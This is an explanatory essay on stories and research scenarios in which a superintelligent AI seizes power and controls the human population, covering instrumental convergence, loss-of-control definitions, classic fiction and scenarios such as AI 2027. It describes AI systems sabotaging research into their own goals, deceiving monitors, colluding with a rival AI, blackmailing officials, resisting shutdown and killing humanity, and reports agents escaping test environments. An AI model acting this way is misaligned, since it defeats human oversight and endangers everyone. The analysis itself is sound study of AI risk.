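# Stories of a superintelligent AI that rules the world and controls the human population, and their use in public debate about AI risk

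## What the scenario claims

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes, suddenly or gradually. In one recurring version, the AI governs people instead of wiping them out. Typically, a company builds an AI system that outthinks everyone alive, and its operators find that they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Within a few years it runs the power grids, factories and armies, and no coalition of people can dislodge it. Humanity survives, fed, housed and perhaps even healthy, but the system fixes the size of the population and requires a permit for each birth, and people cannot appeal its decisions.

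That picture bundles five claims.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks.
2. People lose control of it.
3. It gains lasting power over the world.
4. It keeps humans alive under its rule.
5. It limits their numbers.

The scenario claims that a superintelligence exists, that people lose control, and that the machine gains it. Each claim can be true while the next is false. A superintelligence might run for decades under working human supervision. People might also lose control without any machine gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people lose control if the software behind their country's food supply breaks down, even though nobody else gains it. According to the paper,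 this can happen with systems far below superintelligence.

An AI that gained lasting power might leave no humans alive to rule. In *The Problem* (2024), the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for halting the race to superintelligence and gives human extinction as the expected outcome of building one with anything like current methods. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of extinction at around 25% if misaligned AIs take over, and the expected death toll at about half of the people now alive. Redwood presents these figures as guesses, but they imply that some humans would probably survive a takeover.

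*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible civilizational collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its say over the long-term future. Disempowered people could still be prosperous and have as many children as they wanted.

The probability of the whole picture is therefore a product: the chance of the first claim, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list. Even at a generous 80% for each step, all five come out at about 33%. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio used the same kind of decomposition for a broader catastrophe in an essay from the GPT-4 period, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Bengio asks for four probabilities: that superhuman AI becomes affordable to a midsize company within ten years (A), that someone then orders it to do something catastrophic (B), that someone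 makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C), and that existing defences hold anyway (D). The risk is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The middle bracket combines B and C because either is enough, and it treats them as independent. With made-up values of 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%, the answer is 9%. The formula doesn't supply the inputs, but two people can use it to find which input they disagree about.

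### Control, misalignment and takeover

Loss of control, in its everyday sense, is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that affect them. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that Bengio chaired, uses the term only for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, refers to risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An agent that operated outside its operators' control for a weekend would arguably fit the European definition but fall well short of the international one, which is the only one of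 the two close to what the stories describe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also names three conditions for what it calls active loss of control: capabilities that can undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily that they have less and less say. This overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which economic, political and cultural influence slowly passes from people to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme form of that process, in which AI systems supply most economic value and perform most functions of government, and citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy inside their own states. AI systems could therefore come to rule a living population without a coup or even a single ruler.

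Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can arise because the stated goal was a poor stand-in for the real one, or because the system learned the wrong thing from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment also comes in degrees, and some cases are too slight to fear. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a system which valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned.

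Some writers use a narrower definition of takeover than the one at the start. Redwood Research counts only cases where misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes power that AIs get from humans through deals the AIs largely keep. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between domination, where AI disempowers people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitation, where it undermines their power to get desirable things, and disenfranchisement, where it takes over the key role in determining humanity's future. The story of the machine that issues birth permits is an example of domination.

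### From a goal to power

The usual argument for expecting AI systems to seek power starts with a system that has some goal in the outside world and picks whatever actions further it. The system does not have to hate people or be conscious. If its goal is to fetch coffee, staying on serves that goal because it cannot fetch coffee once someone switches it off. Keeping the goal intact also helps, because if someone retrains the system to make tea, it will bring less coffee. More money, computing power and information would help with almost any goal. People can switch the system off, retrain it and use up the same resources, so they are a potential obstacle whatever its goal is. A capable planner could work this out even if nobody programmed it to seek power.

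Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that very different agents are likely to share them. The argument in *The Veto Variable* (2026) needs only the premise that humans are a liability for securing a goal, and does not require the AI to dislike them. In the standard illustration, which Thorstad quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

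The argument for catastrophe needs three more premises, which Tarsney (2025) spells out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The first is that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good goals. The second is that developers can't be very confident, before release, that they have trained out the tendency to pursue power. The third is that a superhuman agent that values power would endanger humanity, whether by succeeding in its pursuit, by the goals it then achieves or by the means it uses along the way.

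The main reason for doubt is that an agent won't necessarily do what would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Showing that many agents will pursue power is harder than showing that power is useful for many goals, and showing that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses its standing is much harder still. Only that last claim supports a takeover. *The Veto Variable* concedes part of this, accepting that the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict behavior. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that resistance to shutdown implies catastrophe only with substantial extra assumptions.

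Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker than the logical point. Thorstad put Russell's cancer case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. But Bengio had already argued that a system may understand what people want and still not do it. Replying in a chat window is also very different from working unsupervised for months with real resources at stake.

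Tarsney takes a middle position on instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent compares options by the best prospects each one leaves open. If one option leaves open everything another does and more, no goal can favour the second. In most choices, though, each option leaves open some prospects that the other closes, so nobody can predict what the agent will choose without knowing its goal. An option that offers near-absolute power leaves almost every prospect open. Instrumental convergence is thus a poor guide to an AI system's ordinary choices, but a better one in the extreme case where the system has a real chance of controlling everything.

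Even in its strongest form, the argument shows only that an AI would gain lasting power. An agent can remove an obstacle, fence it off, bargain with it or ignore it, and the steps above give no reason to expect an AI to keep eight hundred million humans. The claims that humans survive under AI rule and that the AI limits their numbers need separate reasons.

### Forms of population control

Population control means deliberately regulating how many humans exist. A ruler could limit births through permits, sterilisation or persuasion, kill people until the population reached a target, or keep a breeding population of a chosen size alive and let everyone else die. Limiting births takes generations, so it requires a patient ruler and a stable administration, whereas mass killing requires overwhelming force for a short time. Keeping a breeding population makes sense only if the ruler has some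 reason to want humans around and a reason not to want many.

The word "deliberate" excludes a population crash that is a side effect of something else. Redwood Research, for example, expects many of the deaths after a takeover to come from industrial expansion, as AI systems wreck the environment people live in. A human government that used AI to enforce birth quotas would be practising population control, but this also falls outside the scenario because the AI would be the government's instrument rather than the ruler.

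### Scenarios, forecasts, thought experiments and warnings

A scenario describes a sequence of possible events, and its writers need not think it likely, but people often read it as a forecast. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month narrative that a group of forecasters published in 2025. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that such possibilities are not established forecasts, since many depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

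A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, so others can compare it with events or other estimates. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and elsewhere putting the existential threat above 50%. Redwood Research's 25% is also a forecast, but a conditional one that does not estimate how likely a takeover is in the first place.

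Russell's cancer cure is a thought experiment meant to isolate one idea, that a good goal can allow terrible means. Objecting that no hospital would buy such a system misses the point. A warning, by contrast, calls for action, and it can be reasonable at quite low probabilities if the stakes are high enough. In a one-sentence statement that MIRI reproduces, the Center for AI Safety asks the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or mechanism, and it doesn't mention a machine that governs a surviving population.

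### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems now do work that few people can match, and they increasingly do it alone. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that by February the length of cyber tasks that models complete on their own was doubling in under five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved even faster.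 Agents from several companies have broken out of test environments, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

Superintelligence has not arrived, though Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, has written that it "is arriving". There have been episodes of loss of control, but developers still decide what to train and when. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* noted that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. It is uncertain how long developers will be able to make such decisions. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the AI Security Institute finds no reliable evidence that current safety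 techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The other three of the scenario's five claims (lasting world power, rule over living humans and limits on their number) remain entirely hypothetical.

Different parts of the scenario need different kinds of evidence. Novels and films can show where the idea of a ruling AI comes from and which steps storytellers skip. Scenarios by researchers and campaigners show which steps specialists feel obliged to explain. Nobody has observed a ruling AI, so the only way to judge whether it would cap the human population is to reason about its motives and the resources involved. Psychological experiments can test whether added detail makes a story seem more likely than it is, and whether messages about catastrophe change what people believe or do. Surveys can establish what the public expects, and records from newsrooms, campaigns and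 parliaments can establish who uses the idea and for what purpose. Tests and incident reports on AI systems provide evidence about loss of control and a little about the pursuit of power. They can also help to settle whether stories in the training data influence how the systems behave.

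## Machine rule and population control in fiction

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) closes with "The Evitable Conflict", a short story set in the 2050s, when Earth's economy follows the instructions of four enormous computers, the Machines. People obey the Machines willingly because doing so has ended war, unemployment and famine. The officials nominally in charge have little left to do, and one of them cheerfully calls the job a sinecure. Engineers built the Machines by designing an artificial brain, using it to design a more complicated one, and repeating the step about ten times, so humans can no longer check the result.

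The plot starts with small errors. A steel company overproduces, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output drops at a Spanish mercury mine. Stephen Byerley, who holds the highest office on Earth, suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking orders from a computer, and wants to outlaw it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines are making the errors on purpose. Asimov's robots cannot injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. Calvin reasons that the Machines, which serve everybody, now apply that law to humanity as a whole, and that the worst harm they can foresee is their own destruction. They therefore make small mistakes, each of which causes some member of the Society to lose a factory or a post. Disobeying a Machine doesn't work, because it learns how far each executive tends to stray from its instructions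 and adjusts the next ones to compensate.

So Asimov had written a version of instrumental convergence by 1950, with a goal that hardly anyone could object to. Within the story, though, this explanation is only Calvin's guess. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the errors, it replies only that the matter "admits of no explanation".

Asimov lists the population of each region, 3.3 billion people in all. About 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950, so he was projecting growth, though the total looks low now that the world has more than eight billion. Europe's population has been shrinking for half a century, while the Tropics are growing, more through immigration than through births, and nobody issues birth permits. Calvin says that a farming civilisation with fewer people might turn out to be best for humanity, in which case the Machines would steer towards it without telling anyone. But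 she also mentions total urbanisation, a caste society and anarchy as possibilities, and Asimov gives no sign that the Machines have chosen any of them.

Byerley finds Calvin's theory horrible, but Calvin finds it rather wonderful. Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, reads the story as an early statement of Asimov's liking for central rule, and cites a 1987 editorial in which Asimov preferred government by a distant bureaucrat to one by the neighbourhood bully. On that reading, the story is at least half utopian. Reger also describes a much later novel, *Robots and Empire* (1985), in which two robots allow a plot to make Earth slowly uninhabitable because it will push people to settle the galaxy. Their decision is closer to a population policy than anything the Machines do, and its aim is expansion.

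In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Universal's 1970 film adaptation, the American government gives a sealed computer control of its nuclear missiles, expecting an unemotional machine to keep the peace more reliably than people do. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two demand a permanent link. When the governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it, and then they rule by threat. Colossus wants to end war, as its builders did, but it also wants to grow. In the film, it orders a larger complex built on Crete, which requires evicting half a million people.

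Colossus mentions overpopulation once in the film, in a broadcast to the world. Turner Classic Movies' entry, *The Forbin Project*, quotes it promising that under its absolute authority it will solve "Famine, over-population, disease". Colossus doesn't explain how. It might mean contraception and schools or something much worse, and the film ends without showing which. Colossus kills thousands of people, but to punish disobedience, not to reach a target population.

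Scientists try to end Colossus's rule by overloading the computer, and technicians secretly begin replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes. Colossus has the programmers shot and detonates two warheads as a warning. The film ends with Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, swearing that he will never love it, while the novel ends on a doubtful "Never?" In Jones's sequels, Martians help disable Colossus, then reveal that they want half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of its people.

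### Stories that limit human numbers

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) includes birth permits, which Asimov and Jones leave out. Its characters live alone in underground cells and depend on a worldwide Machine for food, air and company. A committee refuses one of them, Kuno, permission to become a father because his is not a type that the Machine wants to continue. Kuno's mother sometimes asks for euthanasia after giving a bad lecture, but the Machine turns her down under a rule that keeps the population from shrinking, which is that deaths must not exceed births. The Machine eventually breaks down without anyone overthrowing it, and by then nobody understands it well enough to repair it.

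Slocombe (2020), in *Machine Visions*, discusses Forster's story together with Asimov's and connects such bodiless AIs with an older habit of seeing society as a machine, which goes back at least to an 1829 essay by Thomas Carlyle. This may explain why the Machine's intelligence matters so little to Forster, since Kuno would have much the same complaint against a large enough bureaucracy.

The film *Logan's Run* (1976) is the plainest case of a computer that kills people to keep their numbers down. Rob Nixon writes in TCM's *Logan's Run* that in 2274 the survivors of a catastrophe live in a domed city near Washington, and the computers that run it order everyone to die at thirty to control the population. Human police called Sandmen hunt down anyone who tries to escape. The opening caption, which Transparency Now's *Logan's Run* reproduces, lists overpopulation, war and pollution among the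 disasters the inhabitants survived. The filmmakers don't explain how the computers came to be in charge.

Killing everyone at thirty is an odd way to limit a population. Suppose 10,000 babies are born in the city each year. If everyone lives to eighty, the city holds 800,000 people, and if everyone dies at thirty, it holds 300,000. The killing shrinks the city once. After that, growth still depends on births, because people can easily have several children by thirty. The computer could keep the population steady by limiting births, without killing any adults. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry on *Logan's Run* calls the film's youth autocracy "riddled with contradiction", and this policy is a fair example.

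In the novel *Logan's Run*, by William F. Nolan and George Clayton Johnson, people die at twenty-one. The film raises the age to thirty. According to TCM, Nolan and Johnson accepted the change largely because it let the studio cast more experienced actors, a reason unrelated to population policy. In the film, the computer's rule ends when its interrogation of Logan, a captured Sandman, confuses it so badly that it destroys itself and the city.

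In Neal Shusterman's trilogy of young adult novels, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), an AI rules the world, but humans do the killing that limits the population. The AI, called the Thunderhead, grew out of cloud computing and replaced governments because it did their job better. It is kind, honest and very competent. Medicine has abolished natural death and people still have children, so the population keeps growing. To slow this growth, an order of humans called scythes kills, or "gleans", a set number of people each year. The law forbids the Thunderhead to interfere with them, because the founders wanted humans to keep control over death.

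The AI in these books, the Thunderhead, is forbidden to kill. Scythes do the culling, and much of the cruelty comes from those who learn to enjoy it, while the Thunderhead watches and obeys the law. In the last book, its own solution to overcrowding is to send people to other worlds. Few characters want to get rid of it, and none can. But people do lose its company, because by the end of the second book it has stopped speaking to almost everyone.

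In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots set out to make people happy by removing every trait that seems to stand in the way, including the drive to reproduce. The planet's population dies out, apart from the descendants of a few people who were on an orbital station at the time. This isn't population control, because the robots set no population target, but their attempt to help does more harm than any of the quotas.

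### Rulers and enemies

In *The Terminator* (1984), by contrast, the machine tries to exterminate humanity. The American military trusts a defence network, Skynet, to run its weapons. Skynet comes to regard all humans as a threat and starts a nuclear war. Its machines then round up the survivors, keeping some alive to load the bodies of the rest for disposal. Human guerrillas eventually defeat Skynet, which as a last resort sends an assassin back in time to kill their leader's mother before he is born.

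In *The Matrix* (1999), machines that have won a war against humans grow people in pods as a source of energy and keep their minds busy with a simulated world. This makes little sense as engineering, because a human body gives off no more energy than its food contains. But it gives the machines a reason to keep billions of humans alive, which few stories provide. In the first sequel, *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the machines have destroyed the last free human city five times, and each time they have arranged for twenty-three people, sixteen women and seven men chosen as breeding stock, to found it again.

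Loss of control is obvious in stories of war with machines but can go unnoticed in stories of benevolent rule. In *The Terminator*, it happens on a specific date, and the deaths make it clear to everyone alive. People also know what they are fighting to get back. In "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines' deliberate errors kill nobody, and most people on Earth are better off than their grandparents were. Byerley complains that humanity "has lost its own say in its future", but he can't prove it, and none of the four regional officials he visits thinks there is a serious problem.

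The remedies differ as well. Someone who took *The Terminator* as a guide would keep computers away from nuclear weapons and make sure the off switch worked. That would have stopped Colossus, but it wouldn't help Byerley, whose Machines command no weapons and can't force anyone to obey. He needs a world that could still feed itself without them. An official in the Tropics assures him that the region could manage if it had to, but nobody in the story tries. By the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Machines' rise is a passive loss of control, because people come to rely on them. It becomes an active loss of control when the Machines quietly remove their opponents.

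This doesn't make the gentler stories more realistic in every way. Asimov assumes that engineers have built a concern for human welfare into every robot, which people who worry about misalignment doubt anyone can do. Asimov also saw how the safeguard might fail. Reger describes "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which two robots reason that they are more rational than people and so have a better claim to be called human, which would mean that the law protecting human beings protects robots first.

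### What the content studies counted

A handful of famous works can't show what is typical. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) tried a more systematic approach, comparing 115 fictional AI systems. Seven members of Japan's association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, chose the systems for variety, influence and originality. Two experts then scored traits such as friendliness, consciousness, human shape and connection to a network on a five-point scale. Their scores agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (the measure corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). A clustering program then grouped systems with similar scores.

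It produced four types. The largest has 46 humanlike characters, such as Astro Boy. Another 26 are "buddies", which work with people and often take the form of a vehicle, like the spaceship computer HAL 9000 in *2001*. Eighteen are simple, inflexible machines. The remaining 25 are "infrastructure", networked systems with wide abilities, such as Skynet.

A ruling superintelligence would belong in the infrastructure group. That group includes Skynet, but its average friendliness was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the humanlike characters' 0.84. Its most common job, with 15 cases, was managing facilities. Osawa and colleagues did not score whether an AI takes power, whether anyone can remove it or what happens to the size of the population, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common ruling machines are or how many of them limit the human population.

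The sample used by Osawa and colleagues includes only the most distinctive AI from each work, and *I, Robot* serves as an example of the humanlike type. They report that every infrastructure AI in the sample dates from 1970 or later, and link the type to the spread of computers and telecommunications. But Asimov's Machines (1950) and Jones's Colossus (1966) both seem to fit the type, so the experts probably left them out or the scoring put them in another group. The sample is also almost entirely Japanese and American, and only seven of the 115 systems first appeared in films.

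The evidence for film is broader but looser. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) is based on four workshops that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held with a Cambridge research centre for more than 150 participants. The participants concluded that popular stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a humanlike body and to present extremes of hope or fear. One speaker had searched a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI. This finding doesn't show what share of those films have the theme, or whether the machine in them rules, rebels or malfunctions. The Royal Society cautions that the paper is not a systematic review.

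Researchers at the University of Tsukuba have since studied fiction about people and AI living together, and found that the AI characters vary widely in their roles and in how independently they act. The conquering machine is therefore one of many kinds of AI character, though possibly the one people remember best.

A study of texts cannot establish whether audiences remember a story or believe it. Researchers would have to ask them. Many people enjoy *The Terminator* and think it silly. Osawa and colleagues treat science fiction as a good indicator of how the public perceives technology, but they measured the content of stories that seven experts had picked.

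### What drama requires

The film *I, Robot* (2004) is a Hollywood version of "The Evitable Conflict". In it, a central computer called VIKI reinterprets its duty to protect people as a duty to govern them, which is roughly Calvin's theory in the story. Asimov's story consists almost entirely of conversations, while the film adds open conflict. VIKI sends robots into the streets of Chicago to enforce a curfew, crowds fight back, and a detective played by Will Smith destroys the computer by injecting microscopic robots into its core.

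The film now has a villain, a visible conflict and a human who can win. There are practical reasons for all three. The Royal Society points out that film and television need bodies to show on screen, and that storytelling in general favours human actors in human dramas. Calvin complains that the Machines lack personality, which makes them nearly useless as characters. Colossus has a voice and gives speeches about human pride, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes it as "emotionless, arrogant".

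When a story has a villain, the danger depends on what that one character wants. This leaves little room for an AI that does harm without ill will, or for gradual disempowerment, which has no confrontation to film and might please most of the people taking part. Birth limits also work too slowly for drama, and their victims are mainly people who never exist. Death at thirty gives the story a visible victim with a deadline and a reason to run, which may be why *Logan's Run* uses it despite the arithmetic.

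The need for a human who can win probably distorts these stories' picture of AI more than any other plot requirement. Skynet can plan a nuclear war in an instant but still loses to guerrillas. The computer in *Logan's Run* governs a whole city but breaks down after one puzzling answer. A system far more capable than its opponents would presumably have foreseen these threats, but that would leave little story to tell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the pull towards scenarios that make a good plot "good-story bias".

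There are exceptions to this pattern. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* ends with the computer still in command. The film took only about $309,000 at the American box office on a budget of $2 million, but the bleak ending may not be the reason, since it opened in a single cinema without publicity. Novelists have more freedom, but they also have trouble with friendly machines that have too much power. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer named Mike helps the Moon's colonists win their independence and could then have run their new country, but Heinlein has an explosion wipe out its personality, leaving an ordinary computer.

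Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a rich civilisation run by vast artificial Minds. Its citizens do more or less as they please, and nobody rations births. The Royal Society calls the novels fiction's most sustained attempt to imagine benevolent government by AI. But Banks sets most of the plots at the edges of the Culture, among spies, mercenaries and wars with other societies, because there is more conflict there.

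## Scenarios written by researchers and campaigners

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about the future of AI, with a story of a nonviolent takeover. Nautilus published the same story as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company, secretly builds a superintelligent system called Prometheus. It first earns money from online piecework, then makes animated films for a streaming service. The Omegas pass its research reports to human engineers a few at a time, which sets off a technology boom, and later use online media to swing elections. Impett's *Prometheus Wired* describes the result as a world state under the company's control.

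Prometheus, the AI in Tegmark's story, persuades people by fairly ordinary means. Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018) quotes a passage in which blockbuster films and slick documentaries about nuclear winter appear during a wider push to reduce the risk of nuclear war. By the end, a handful of people rule the world through the AI, which has not taken control itself. In Impett's summary, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would eventually escape their control.

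Tegmark says he wants readers to discuss what kind of future they want, so a later chapter lays out twelve possible outcomes, none of them offered as a forecast. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) defines one of these, the benevolent dictator, as an AI that openly runs society and enforces strict rules, with most people's approval. In the book, this AI has abolished poverty and disease, and people can choose between regions devoted to art, learning, religion or pleasure. It bans weapons and rival superintelligences. It also limits births for sustainability, which some of its subjects resent.

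Because it includes limits on births, Tegmark's benevolent dictator story contains all five claims of the scenario. But he mentions the limits only in passing, as one of several complaints about a society that most of its members like.

In the "zookeeper" outcome, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark suggests that it might want at least a minimal breeding population for the same reason people keep pandas, as a curiosity that takes few resources to keep. Here too the AI both rules the world and controls the human population, but the outcome is grimmer. In a third outcome, called "descendants", AIs gently replace humanity. They give every person a lovable robot child, phase humans out through a global one-child policy, and treat the last generations so well that they feel lucky. These AIs limit births to end the human population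 rather than to hold it steady.

Innovation Vista, a consultancy, sorts the twelve outcomes into five in which superintelligence and people coexist, four in which something prevents superintelligence, and three in which humanity dies out. Tegmark aimed to cover a wide range of outcomes, so the proportions don't measure how likely each kind is.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present the scenario in *AI 2027* as their best guess. They describe their goal as "predictive accuracy", but admit that the task is impossible to do well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the others wrote the scenario one period at a time, then threw it away and did it again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They say that they weren't aiming for a particular ending, and that everything after 2026 is much less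 certain than what comes before.

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, and its human staff can barely follow what they do. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at hard tasks, but has rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 comes to care about research progress and sees its official rules as an annoyance, much as a chief executive might see regulations.

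An older model assigned to monitor Agent-4 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own goals. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. In October a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains influence mainly by being useful. It gives officials better advice than anyone else can, trades favours, mostly follows the rules and blackmails someone only when it is sure of getting away with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

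DeepCent's AI is also misaligned, and the two systems strike a bargain. In 2029 both governments celebrate a peace agreement under which they replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1. The two AIs design it to carry out their bargain, though it officially serves both countries. By then most people either collect a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of their old jobs. Most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but people trust them more with each week that passes without treachery.

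In mid-2030, people are in the way of Consensus-1's factories and solar panels, so it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and uses drones to kill the few survivors. Afterwards it stores scans of human brains and breeds humanlike creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", which sit in offices and approve of everything. These creatures are the closest the race ending comes to a managed population, but they aren't people. The ending fully includes the first three claims: someone builds a superintelligence, people lose control of it, and it gains lasting power. Humans live under AI rule for about two years, but nobody limits their births.

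In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets Agent-4's copies share thoughts, questions isolated copies separately and catches them contradicting one another. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds a series of models that are easier to inspect, which leads to an obedient superintelligence in 2028. DeepCent's AI remains misaligned and settles for a share of the resources in space. By about 2030, people are colonizing the solar system, and most countries have joined a world government that is called the United Nations but controlled by the US government.

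Humans survive and multiply in this version, and nothing limits their numbers. But the superintelligence takes orders from a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, and the scenario leaves open whether the committee surrenders its power to elected bodies or keeps it for good. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, which is harsher than the text. However, Kokotajlo and colleagues think the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and they warn readers not to take it as a plan.

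### Changes to the dates

The year in the title has caused confusion. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were later. At publication, co-author Scott Alexander disclosed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, had already moved to 2028 (*Introducing AI 2027*). Some news reports later compared the team's new medians with 2027 instead of the old medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The team complained about this in a January 2026 post, according to Longterm Wiki's summary.

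Even so, the dates moved, first later and then earlier. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his own median estimate for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

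The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

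Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite conclusion from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish reliably grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. The two sides measure different things at different companies. A laboratory can speed up a lot with agents that fail at long, messy assignments if staff give them enough short ones. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, which seems reasonable when the evidence is this new.

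These revisions concern how soon AI can automate AI research. They do not bear directly on the ending, because the plot also requires, among other things, misaligned goals, successful deception and a decision to kill.

In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it does recommend. In it, the United States and China agree to verify that neither is racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says he wants companies to be open about everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their work.

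### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to argue for an international halt to building superintelligence. The middle part of the book tells how an AI called Sable kills everybody. They present the plot as one of many ways this could happen, and are confident only about the ending. They compare this to a novice playing chess against a top program, who can predict losing but not the moves.

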